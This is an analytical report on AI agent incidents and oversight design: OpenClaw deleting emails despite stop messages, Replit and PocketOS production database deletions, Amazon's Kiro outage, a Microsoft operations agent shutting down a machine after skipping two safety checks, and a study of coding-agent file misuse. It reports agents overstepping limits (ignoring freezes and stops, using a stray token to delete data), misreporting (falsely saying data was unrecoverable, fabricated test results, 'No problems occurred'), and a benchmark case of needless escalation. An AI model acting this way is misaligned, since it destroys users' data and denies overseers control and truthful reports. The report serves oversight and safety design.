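Accounts of the damage differ. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. A speaker quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, calls the deletion irreversible, but the commands in the screenshot refer to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. More than 200 emails probably left the inbox, but it isn't clear that Yue lost them for good.

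### Why it started and why it did not stop

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary of the conversation left out her instruction to wait. This fits the way such software works, but it is her own diagnosis. Another user suspected leftover instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find, might have missed something, and hadn't figured that part out.

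A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why three new messages failed to stop it. Their wording is a more likely reason for that.

OpenClaw's harness aborts the run if an incoming message is a stop phrase. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the earlier version recognised only "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and the word had to be the whole message. The developers' tests had even checked that "stop please" would not count.

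The change added 14 phrases, including two of Yue's messages word for word. Test version 2026.2.24 added the third message, according to release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published within days of her post.

| What Yue typed | Earlier version | After the code change | Test version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not do that | Ordinary message | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| Stop don't do anything | Ordinary message | Stops the run | Stops the run |
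| STOP OPENCLAW | Ordinary message | Stops the run | Stops the run |

Someone on X told Yue that "stop" by itself would have worked, and PC Gamer noticed that she never sent the word alone. She typed three clear orders to stop, but they may not have triggered the stop command.

If the harness treats an order as an ordinary message, the order may also have to wait, like a queued correction in Claude Code. By default, current versions of OpenClaw deliver it after the running tool calls finish, but under other settings they hold it until the whole run ends.

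The delay therefore depends on how the agent has divided the work. Suppose it deletes four emails a second and the user objects after 12 seconds, when 48 are gone. If each command deletes 20 emails, the model receives the objection after about 15 seconds, with 60 gone. If one command loops through 1,000 emails, the model receives it after 250 seconds, with all 1,000 gone. The objection is also only text in the prompt, so the model may misread it or keep deleting.

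None of these explanations has been confirmed in Yue's case. The lost instruction is the best-supported reason for the deletions because she had access to the agent and gave that explanation herself. The short list of stop phrases closely fits the way the stop failed, but the published accounts don't give the version she was running, and neither the code change nor the release notes mention her. No direct evidence shows how long her messages waited.

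Afterwards, the agent apologized to her and said it had saved a hard rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction in the chat, but the model still has to follow it.

### A bot the company could not do without

Wang and colleagues group Yue's case with one at an Australian telecommunications company, where they say a bot kept sending out technicians despite staff attempts to stop it. The original account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), describes a different problem. Its writer claims to have seen the events up close but doesn't name the company, and the database lists no other report of the incident.

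In early 2018, the company routed every network incident through the bot, hoping to cut its operating costs by more than 25%. The bot ran a series of checks, then took one of three preset actions: fix the fault remotely, send a technician, or pass the case to a human operator. Within weeks, the company realised it was sending far too many technicians, the most expensive option. The bot also mishandled cases that needed an operator's understanding of the situation.

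The bot sat between customers and operators, so either it handled every incident or people did. The company had already let go of the staff who could have taken over, so it kept the bot running while a separate project to repair it went on for more than a year. The alleged cost was about $11 million.

The account describes no ignored stop command like Yue's. The company may well have been able to switch off the bot, but it had no one to do the bot's work. Network faults would have kept arriving after a shutdown, whereas Yue's inbox could safely be left alone once the agent stopped. A stop control is of little use for work that must continue unless there is a fallback. A narrower control might have helped, such as one that let the bot continue remote repairs but required an operator to approve each technician's visit, if enough operators remained to do so.

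### What a working stop needs

First, a stop command needs its own channel, so that the harness or the operating system carries it out without relying on the model. OpenClaw now handles a longer list of phrases this way. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed all three of Yue's messages and "halt", but no longer listed "wait", one of the original six words. A user in a hurry can't be expected to remember a changing list, and a natural phrase such as "stop deleting my emails" is not on it.

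Exact matching helps the harness avoid mistaking a new task, such as "Stop the weekly newsletter", for an order to halt. But missing a real stop command can let the agent delete an inbox, which is worse than the restart that a mistaken stop usually requires. While an agent is working, the harness could reasonably pause on any message that begins with "stop" and ask what the user meant. OpenClaw also offers an "interrupt" setting, under which any new message aborts the current run and starts a new one, so the user doesn't need to know an exact stop phrase.

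The stop must also work from whatever device the person has at hand. OpenClaw's web dashboard has a stop button, but the copy Willison installed served the dashboard only on "localhost", an address that other devices can't reach directly. Users who want that button on their phones have to set up remote access before anything goes wrong. *Panic Stop*, from the smaller project GoClaw, describes an emergency phrase that works in the project's web page, Telegram, WhatsApp and the terminal.

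All of these controls need the agent's own software to respond. A user can also revoke the agent's access to the mailbox through their Google account, which doesn't depend on that software and can be done from a phone. This might have prevented further deletions without Yue having to run to the Mac mini, though it is unclear from reports of the incident whether she considered it.

People also need to know how long a stop takes and whether it has worked. OpenClaw's guide gives no maximum delay, although the reply to "/stop" includes the number of sub-agents stopped. In February 2026, Willison tried a new Claude Code feature for directing a session on a computer from a phone. When he restarted the program on the computer, the existing session returned unexplained errors instead of a message that it had ended. He expected Anthropic to fix such problems quickly, but until then a user who saw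 the error could not tell whether the agent had stopped or only the connection had failed.

Stopping the conversation may not stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's "/stop" aborts the run, clears queued messages and stops the sub-agents. But according to its guide, users should ask the agent to kill any commands running in the background, so stopping those depends on the model again. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, by contrast, describes a "/stop" that kills all running background processes.

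Finally, the designer has to decide what state a stop leaves the work in. OpenClaw's guide doesn't define that state. After a stop, an email agent could simply move no more messages, leave those already moved in the trash, and give the user a list of them. A bot that dispatches technicians would also need to identify booked visits that haven't happened yet, so that someone can cancel them.

Current products therefore only partly meet these requirements. OpenClaw has improved most on the first, the separate channel. It offers less certainty about delay and unfinished work, and its reach depends on the user's setup.

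### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

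The wording covers the state a system is in after it stops, which many chat commands don't address. It doesn't specify a separate channel for the stop command, access from any device or a maximum delay. A provider could argue that a typed phrase is a "similar procedure", but a phrase that the software often fails to recognise would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may achieve little. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the tests.

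A personal email agent would normally fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Sorting one's own mail is not a listed use, however much damage a mistake could do. The telecommunications bot would probably also fall outside the article, unless it counted as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

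Article 14 does not yet apply even to high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Software can change category under the Act when someone gives it a different purpose. Filtering job applications is a listed use, so a company that set up an existing email agent to do this could become the agent's provider and have to supply the stop control itself.

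## Deleted production databases: Replit and PocketOS

Yue reached her computer while the agent was still deleting emails. Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane each lost a production database and learned of it only after the agent had finished, too late for a stop command. They needed a surviving copy of the data. Both at first had reason to believe that no recent copy existed, but both eventually got their data back.

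### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a platform that combines a coding agent with hosting for the app and its database. According to a press account reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days directing the agent as it built a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to "freeze" the code, which meant making no further changes. When he returned, he found that the agent had erased the database. Dhaka Stream reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

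In his post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin dated the deletion to the previous day and complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore already had evidence that the agent might not follow a freeze, which was only an instruction to the model, like Yue's request to wait.

It is unclear what led the agent to delete the database. In screenshots Lemkin shared, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

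The missing barrier between test and live data is better documented. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running the app. An agent that builds an app has to be able to change its test data, which here was also the live data. In Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, the company explains that a single shared database made changes simpler but carried risks once an app was live.

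### What the agent said about restoring the data

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. Replit had already written in its guide for new users, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, that rolling back to an earlier checkpoint also reverses database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had backups and offered a "one-click restore" of the whole project.

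Accounts differ on who restored the data. The newsletter The Weekly Swarm reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. According to heise, the app was only a demo, but the data was real and Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. A user in that position could easily give up on data that is still recoverable, or start rebuilding on top of it. The platform's documentation or support staff would have been a better source on recovery than the agent that had just deleted the database.

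### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 he had an agent working on what he calls a routine task in staging, a test version of the software. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it ran into a credential mismatch (some login details did not match) and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage similar to a disk. The volume was at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and held the production database.

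To delete it, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to another service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds |
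| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| Saturday morning | Renters arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them |
| During Saturday | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup while Crane helps customers rebuild bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Crane publishes his account; Railway has not told him whether it can recover the data |
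| Sunday 26 April | Railway restores the data |

As in the Davidov case, whether anyone could have stepped in before the harm was done depends on what counts as harm. If the harm was the deletion, someone would have had to notice, understand and stop it within nine seconds. The command identified the volume only by a code, so even a person watching the screen could not have told from the command that the data was live. The error arguably began earlier, when the agent started looking for a token. Crane does not say how long that search took, but an observer might have wondered why a staging task needed a token.

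The harm to the rental companies began when customers turned up on Saturday morning. Railway had most of a day before then to restore the data but didn't do it in time, although the restore took only half an hour once it began. The data wasn't permanently lost, because Railway restored it before the unknown date on which it would have discarded its remaining copies.

### What PocketOS got back

Reports conflict partly because they describe different days. Crane wrote his long post on Saturday, when he believed the agent had destroyed every recent backup, and many articles repeated his account. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he announced the recovery on Sunday. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows the announcement dated Monday 27 April, which would fit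 a post made late on Sunday in the United States and displayed in a later time zone.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is back up "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Clauday's anonymous article *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* claims that 46 minutes of data were lost, but it gives no source. A small gap would be plausible if Railway restored a snapshot taken shortly before the deletion, but the 46-minute figure is not established.

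It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own. He also says the deletion command made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some of them still existed. It was reasonable for Crane to believe they were gone, because the dashboard showed none and Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Like Lemkin, Crane had wrong information about what he could recover, but Crane's came from the cloud provider.

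Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. The deletion had happened about two days earlier. Crane's Saturday post quotes a reply from Cooper on X but later says Cooper had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when Cooper understood what had happened. Railway could restore a volume within 30 minutes, so most of the delay must have come before anyone who knew how to do it started work.

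### Rebuilding the bookings

PocketOS's customers got working again with a three-month-old backup, but it had none of the reservations made since. Crane spent Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Each source would have supplied only part of a booking. A payment, for example, can identify the renter and the amount without showing which car they reserved.

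These records survived because other companies held them, and the Railway token gave no access to those companies' systems. None was intended as a backup, and they did not match the restored database. Rental companies that had signed up in the previous three months no longer had accounts in it, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

The full recovery on Sunday presumably made much of this work unnecessary. Any bookings taken over the weekend existed only in the stopgap database, so someone may have had to merge them into the recovered one. If Railway had told Crane on Friday evening that a recent copy existed, PocketOS could have waited for it and kept a simple list of new bookings in the meantime.

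### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Much of the press coverage focused on what the agents wrote afterwards. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as a written confession.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. When the model was asked to explain itself, it had its safety rules, a record of the deletion and a demand for an explanation. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely reply in that context, whatever led the model to run the command. The model may have inferred a plausible motive from the record, much as an outsider would.

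Part of the confession can be checked against the session's log, which should show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to before deleting it. That the agent "guessed", or that Replit's agent "panicked", can't be confirmed from any log.

The confession also poorly fits the rule it quotes at length, which forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Crane takes the reply as an admission that the agent broke its safety rules, but a model that had never applied the git rule to cloud storage could have produced the same words by stretching the rule afterwards. These two explanations call for different remedies, since a clearer rule might help with the second but not the first.

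Replit's agent gives a further reason to doubt agents' statements, because it was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data, which he could check. It also reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database. The same caution applies to Davidov's agent, because the main evidence for why it deleted the photos is its own statement that it took the folder to be empty.

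What a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than a confession afterward, though still imperfect. Repeating the task many times would be better still, and a confession from a single run can suggest what to test. An investigator could recreate the credential mismatch with harmless data, then run the agent a hundred times under the original rules and a hundred times under a rule that names cloud storage. If deletions became much rarer under the second rule, the wording probably mattered.

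### Competing explanations for the PocketOS loss

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more of the blame on PocketOS for letting the agent operate with production-level access. Both explanations can be true, so asking what would have happened without each fault is more useful than choosing between them.

A model that reported the credential mismatch and waited would have prevented the loss. But Crane was already using a flagship model with explicit safety rules, and he concedes that such rules are only advisory. He also quotes Cursor's claim in its documentation that its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy production systems. He doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether those guardrails failed or were never active.

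A token that could manage only domains would also have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each is "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or one environment, and that this one had the broadest access available. He admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

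Abdelwahab is right that Crane could have had a narrower token, but that token might not have saved the database. The limits he describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, and Crane needed a limit on which actions the token allowed. The domains probably belonged to the live service, so the token used for them would have needed access to production. Even a token limited to production could presumably have deleted the production volume.

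The third explanation is that the deletion required no confirmation. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can easily type a name, so that step would do little unless the screen also showed that the data was live. A text message to Crane's phone would have been much harder for the agent to answer. Crane would still have had to read it carefully, which most of Claude Code's testers failed to do with dangerous commands. But a rare message that named the production database would be easier to judge than a command containing a code.

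Storing backups with the data could have made the deletion permanent, though it did not cause the deletion. Crane argues that such copies are snapshots rather than backups, because whatever destroys the original can destroy them too. Railway's offsite copies limited the damage, but PocketOS did not know about them and could not restore them itself.

Railway already had one safeguard that would have worked despite all four faults. When a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, they had 48 hours to undo the deletion before Railway erased the volume. The agent's command skipped this delay. Crane knew of the loss within ten minutes, so he could have reversed it on Friday afternoon if the delay had applied.

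### What the companies changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the company will reconsider how it presents the different kinds of token. He recommends connecting agents through a separate Railway service that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". His claim is too strong, because although a fixed set of tools rules out unlisted commands, an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has given it access.

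Cursor's response is harder to trace. Leib attributes the new guardrails to Cursor, but the measures described in Abdelwahab's post are Railway's. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

Replit changed the design that had exposed Lemkin's data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode that let users discuss changes without risking their code. The separation was in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

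Replit's documentation now says that the agent can edit the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies any changes to the database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to production. An agent's mistake during development therefore no longer reaches live data immediately, but it still can if the user publishes without noticing that a table is missing. The user can take as long as they like to check before publishing, though a missing table may be as easy to overlook as other silent defects.

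### A rescue that did not extend to the next customer

In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer wrote that they had added another form of backup after reading Crane's post about PocketOS. But Railway's recovery of the deleted data may have given other customers a false sense of security.

In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The command in the title deletes a group of database tables and everything that depends on them. The user didn't say whether a person or an agent ran it. The dashboard showed no backups, so docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's article and asked for the same help PocketOS had received.

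Railway refused, explaining that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards cover. In this case the data had been deleted inside the database while the volume stayed intact, and Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had made backups. The customer had saved a copy of the remaining database files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log of changes.

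This distinction matters because agents can delete data in either way. Replit's agent removed data from a database, and the platform's rollback covered such changes. If the PocketOS agent had found the database password instead of the Railway token and deleted the tables, the volume would have remained and the new 48-hour delay would not have applied.

Railway offers protection against this kind of loss, but the customer has to enable it beforehand. *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a service that continuously copies a database's log of changes to separate storage, so that a customer can create a new copy of the database as it stood just before a bad command. The guide also recommends a practice restore, because "a backup you have never restored is unverified". docrocket-mad asked Railway to turn on this kind of protection by default, or at least to state clearly that its volume safeguards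 don't cover deletions inside a database.

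## Cloud operations agents at Amazon and Microsoft: borrowed authority and missing evidence

The PocketOS agent could delete because it found a stray token. Companies that run large cloud services also give agents access on purpose, so the agents can repair faults without waiting for an engineer. At Amazon and Microsoft, agents with valid access made changes that a second person or an unfinished safety check might have stopped.

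### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage in parts of mainland China hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

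Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon disputes the cause in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026). It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The company says the outage was limited to one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had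 "broader permissions than expected".

The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute seems to be about where it happened.

Both sides agree that Kiro was involved in the December outage and that the engineer could make production changes without a second approval or with more access than intended. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but how much the agent contributed depends on whether an engineer would have chosen to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates with that claim.

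It is also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson saying that users must configure which actions Kiro can take. If Kiro didn't ask for approval, somebody had presumably changed the default setting that requires it. If Kiro did ask, the engineer said yes, and a better-worded approval prompt might have helped.

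### How an agent inherits a place in an approval process

A two-person rule is useful because two people examine a change and either can refuse it. But the software that enforces the rule may check only which accounts proposed and approved the change. If an agent works through an engineer's account, that software treats the agent's actions as the engineer's, whether or not the engineer has looked at what it is doing.

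Suppose a company requires two people to approve each production change but exempts one engineer because she has run the service for eight years and knows it well. She asks an agent to fix a bug and goes to a meeting. The agent decides to rebuild the service, and the system allows it because the command comes from her account. Nobody has broken a rule, but no person decided to make this change.

Without the exemption, a colleague would still have to approve the rebuild. But the colleague might assume she had already examined it, leaving one real review instead of two. If her account could also approve other people's changes, an agent using it might approve another agent's work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that assigning an action and its review to separate agents provides weaker protection than assigning them to separate people.

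Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited "the engineer's place in a governance process" as well as a set of permissions. They also say that Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off, which goes further than the newspaper's account and would be wrong if the sign-off did not apply to the engineer.

Amazon responded with "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague reviews each change or only who gets access. Reviewing each change restores the second decision, but if the colleague reviews only who gets access, an agent could still delete an environment once the engineer has access.

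Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, separates the two roles more explicitly. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, the agent drafts a repair, and a manager with the administrator role approves it. The engineer's role doesn't allow approval. But administrators can both request and approve actions, and whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, so in a small team the same person may do both.

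When the agent's own identity lacks a permission, an administrator can also let it borrow theirs. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, this authorization can cover every operation in one investigation and ends with the task, so a permission granted for one repair doesn't remain in place for months. But the administrator may grant it before knowing every step the agent will take.

### Three checks out of five

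Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. It describes one failure in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026). The agent was instructed to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). The logging service failed after the agent had completed three checks. The agent then matched the situation to a past case in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine.

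Mehta writes that the agent should have stopped and escalated. He doesn't say what the checks were or what the shutdown disrupted. A deallocated machine can usually be started again, but anything that depends on it may fail in the meantime.

Here two safety checks produced no answer, and the agent proceeded as though they had passed. The past case could not replace them, because they were meant to establish whether the machine was safe to shut down now. For example, a case from last month can't show whether anyone has used a machine in the past hour.

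Past successes can also be misleading as a group. Suppose 100 machines pass the first three checks and 10 of them would fail one of the last two. If the agent follows its instructions, the last two checks exclude those 10 and it shuts down only the other 90. Its record then contains 90 safe shutdowns and no unsafe ones, even though one in ten of the machines that passed the first three checks was unsafe to shut down.

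The loss of the logs was therefore a clear point at which to hand the decision to a person, who might have found the missing information elsewhere, asked the machine's owner, or decided to wait. The agent could have named the machine, reported that three checks had passed and two had not run, and left the machine running until someone replied. Unless the machine was causing harm, waiting would have cost little more than the expense of running it. The agent never asked, so nobody had a chance to take over before the shutdown.

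### When to look again and when to ask

An agent that called a person whenever a log was slow to load would interrupt people too often. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents act when evidence is missing, includes examples of agents both acting too soon and escalating unnecessarily. In one, an agent was asked to export records from three customer organisations when its authorisation covered only two, and it went ahead before recovering the missing evidence. In another, which the benchmark classes as a false abstention, an agent looked up a missing payment status, learned that an invoice was unpaid, and still escalated instead of making the permitted payment.

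These examples don't show how often either error occurs, but they suggest that the agent should first try to recover the missing evidence, for example by querying the logging service again after ten minutes. If it succeeds, it can finish the checks and act. If it fails, it should hand the decision back and explain what it tried.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes letting repair agents act, gather evidence, escalate or deliberately do nothing. Its approval gate accounts for the on-call engineers' workload, the importance of the service and confidence in the diagnosis. Adjusting to workload is risky because a large outage may overwhelm the engineers and knock out the logs at the same time. If the agent asks fewer questions during such an outage, it should also take fewer actions.

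How well a person works as a safeguard also depends on the evidence they receive. Fortune reported in March 2026 on separate outages at Amazon's retail business, one of which Amazon traced to an engineer who followed an agent's inaccurate advice. The engineer was in charge of the change, but the agent had inferred its advice from an outdated internal wiki.

### Reads, changes and deletions

Under Microsoft's production rule in August 2026, as Mehta describes it, the agent can read information without asking, needs a person's approval to make changes, and is blocked from deleting anything. The rule is easy to enforce because it depends on the type of command. It would have required approval for the virtual machine, but the agent acted through a route that the approval policy did not cover.

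The type of command is a rough guide to danger. The rule blocks an agent from deleting an empty test folder, but lets it deallocate a machine that runs a hospital's booking system after one approval, because deallocation counts as a change rather than a deletion.

Customers can also let the agent make changes without approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent waits for approval in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. However, incident response plans, which determine how the agent handles alerts, defaulted to Review in Microsoft's documentation of March 2026 and to Autonomous by October. A team that keeps the new default for a production plan therefore departs from Microsoft's recommendation. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent with read-only access must ask an administrator for permission to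 make changes.

Customers can add their own rules to allow, ask about or deny particular commands. An "ask" rule pauses the agent only in Review mode. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that in Autonomous mode the system approves the command automatically. The rules match the text of a command, so they can single out an important server only if its name or another part of the command shows that it is important.

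### Restarting a test server and a critical one

Microsoft is building a guard that runs outside the agent's reasoning and checks the operation, its target and the evidence together. Low-risk actions supported by current evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with insufficient evidence wait for a person. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of operations agents, describes a similar design in which the agent proposes a change and a gate it cannot bypass requires evidence and approvals. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) adds checks on the result and conditions for rolling the change back.

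An agent might propose the same restart command for two servers whose memory is almost full. One runs tests, and the other processes 40 orders a minute for an online shop. Each restart takes a minute. Restarting the test server would delay a developer, while restarting the shop's server could lose 40 orders.

Under the read-change-delete rule, both restarts wait for approval. Under the planned guard, the agent can restart the test server without approval if the memory reading is current and it has confirmed that no long test is running. If the logs are down and the agent can't confirm this, the restart waits for approval. The shop's restart needs approval even with complete evidence, because the target is critical.

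Waiting can also be risky. If the shop's server has already frozen, the shop loses 400 orders if finding an administrator takes ten minutes, but only 40 if the agent restarts the server immediately and the restart works. The company could decide beforehand, while people have time to think, that the agent may restart a server that has failed two independent health checks.

The guard also needs accurate information about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a guard relying on the same assumption would have allowed it. Mehta calls this part of the design the least settled and gives no error rates for it.

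### The cost in human attention

To illustrate the trade-off, in a hypothetical week an agent proposes 200 changes, 160 to test machines and 40 to critical ones. A tenth of the changes in each group lack current evidence. Reviewing each change properly takes three minutes.

| Rule | Changes reviewed | Review time | Unreviewed changes lacking evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change waits | 200 | 10 h | 0 |
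| Critical changes wait, test changes proceed | 40 | 2 h | 16 |
| Planned guard, if it makes no errors | 56 | 2 h 48 min | 0 |
| Nothing waits | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from separating critical machines from test machines, which customers can already do by choosing a mode for each response plan. Reviewing the 16 test changes that lack evidence accounts for the guard's extra 48 minutes. If the guard mistakenly rated one in 20 critical changes as low risk, two a week would go ahead without review.

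Administrators would have to spend the ten hours in the first row, since only they can approve requests. At ten seconds each, they could get through all 200 requests in 33 minutes, but approval fatigue would then remove most of the protection. Blocking deletions also takes time, because someone has to do them by hand. At ten minutes each, roughly Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* estimate for a manual fix, ten deletions a week would take another hour and 40 minutes.

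The same page includes an example of a 3:47 a.m. request for approval to restart a production app. The request lists the rising memory use, the lack of recent deployments and a past incident that a restart resolved. The past incident is useful here because it accompanies current measurements. But the request has no line for checks that did not run, and an engineer who has just woken up may not think to ask about them.

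Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous. This leaves people fewer requests to review, but they may have approved every request only because they weren't reading closely. Those weeks may also bring only routine incidents and no logging failure, so the team wouldn't learn what the agent does when logs are missing. They could find out by turning off the logs during a trial on a test machine.

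## Undoing what an agent did: experiments with staged changes and recovery

Approval rules and safety checks can stop a harmful change only before the agent makes it. After that, recovery depends on whether anyone notices the change and whether a good copy survives. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files to find out how often people could repair the damage. Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

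Among the incidents and attacks with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The unrecoverable cases include leaked passwords and keys, which a backup cannot make secret again. Where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, admitted the harm in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

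The researchers traced the causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many reports having more than one cause. In a typical model error, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is shell shorthand for that directory. Harnesses often blocked an action in their own file tools but let the agent do the same thing with a shell command. Users contributed mostly by auto-approving everything. In one case that seems to combine all three causes, a user switched off a product's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

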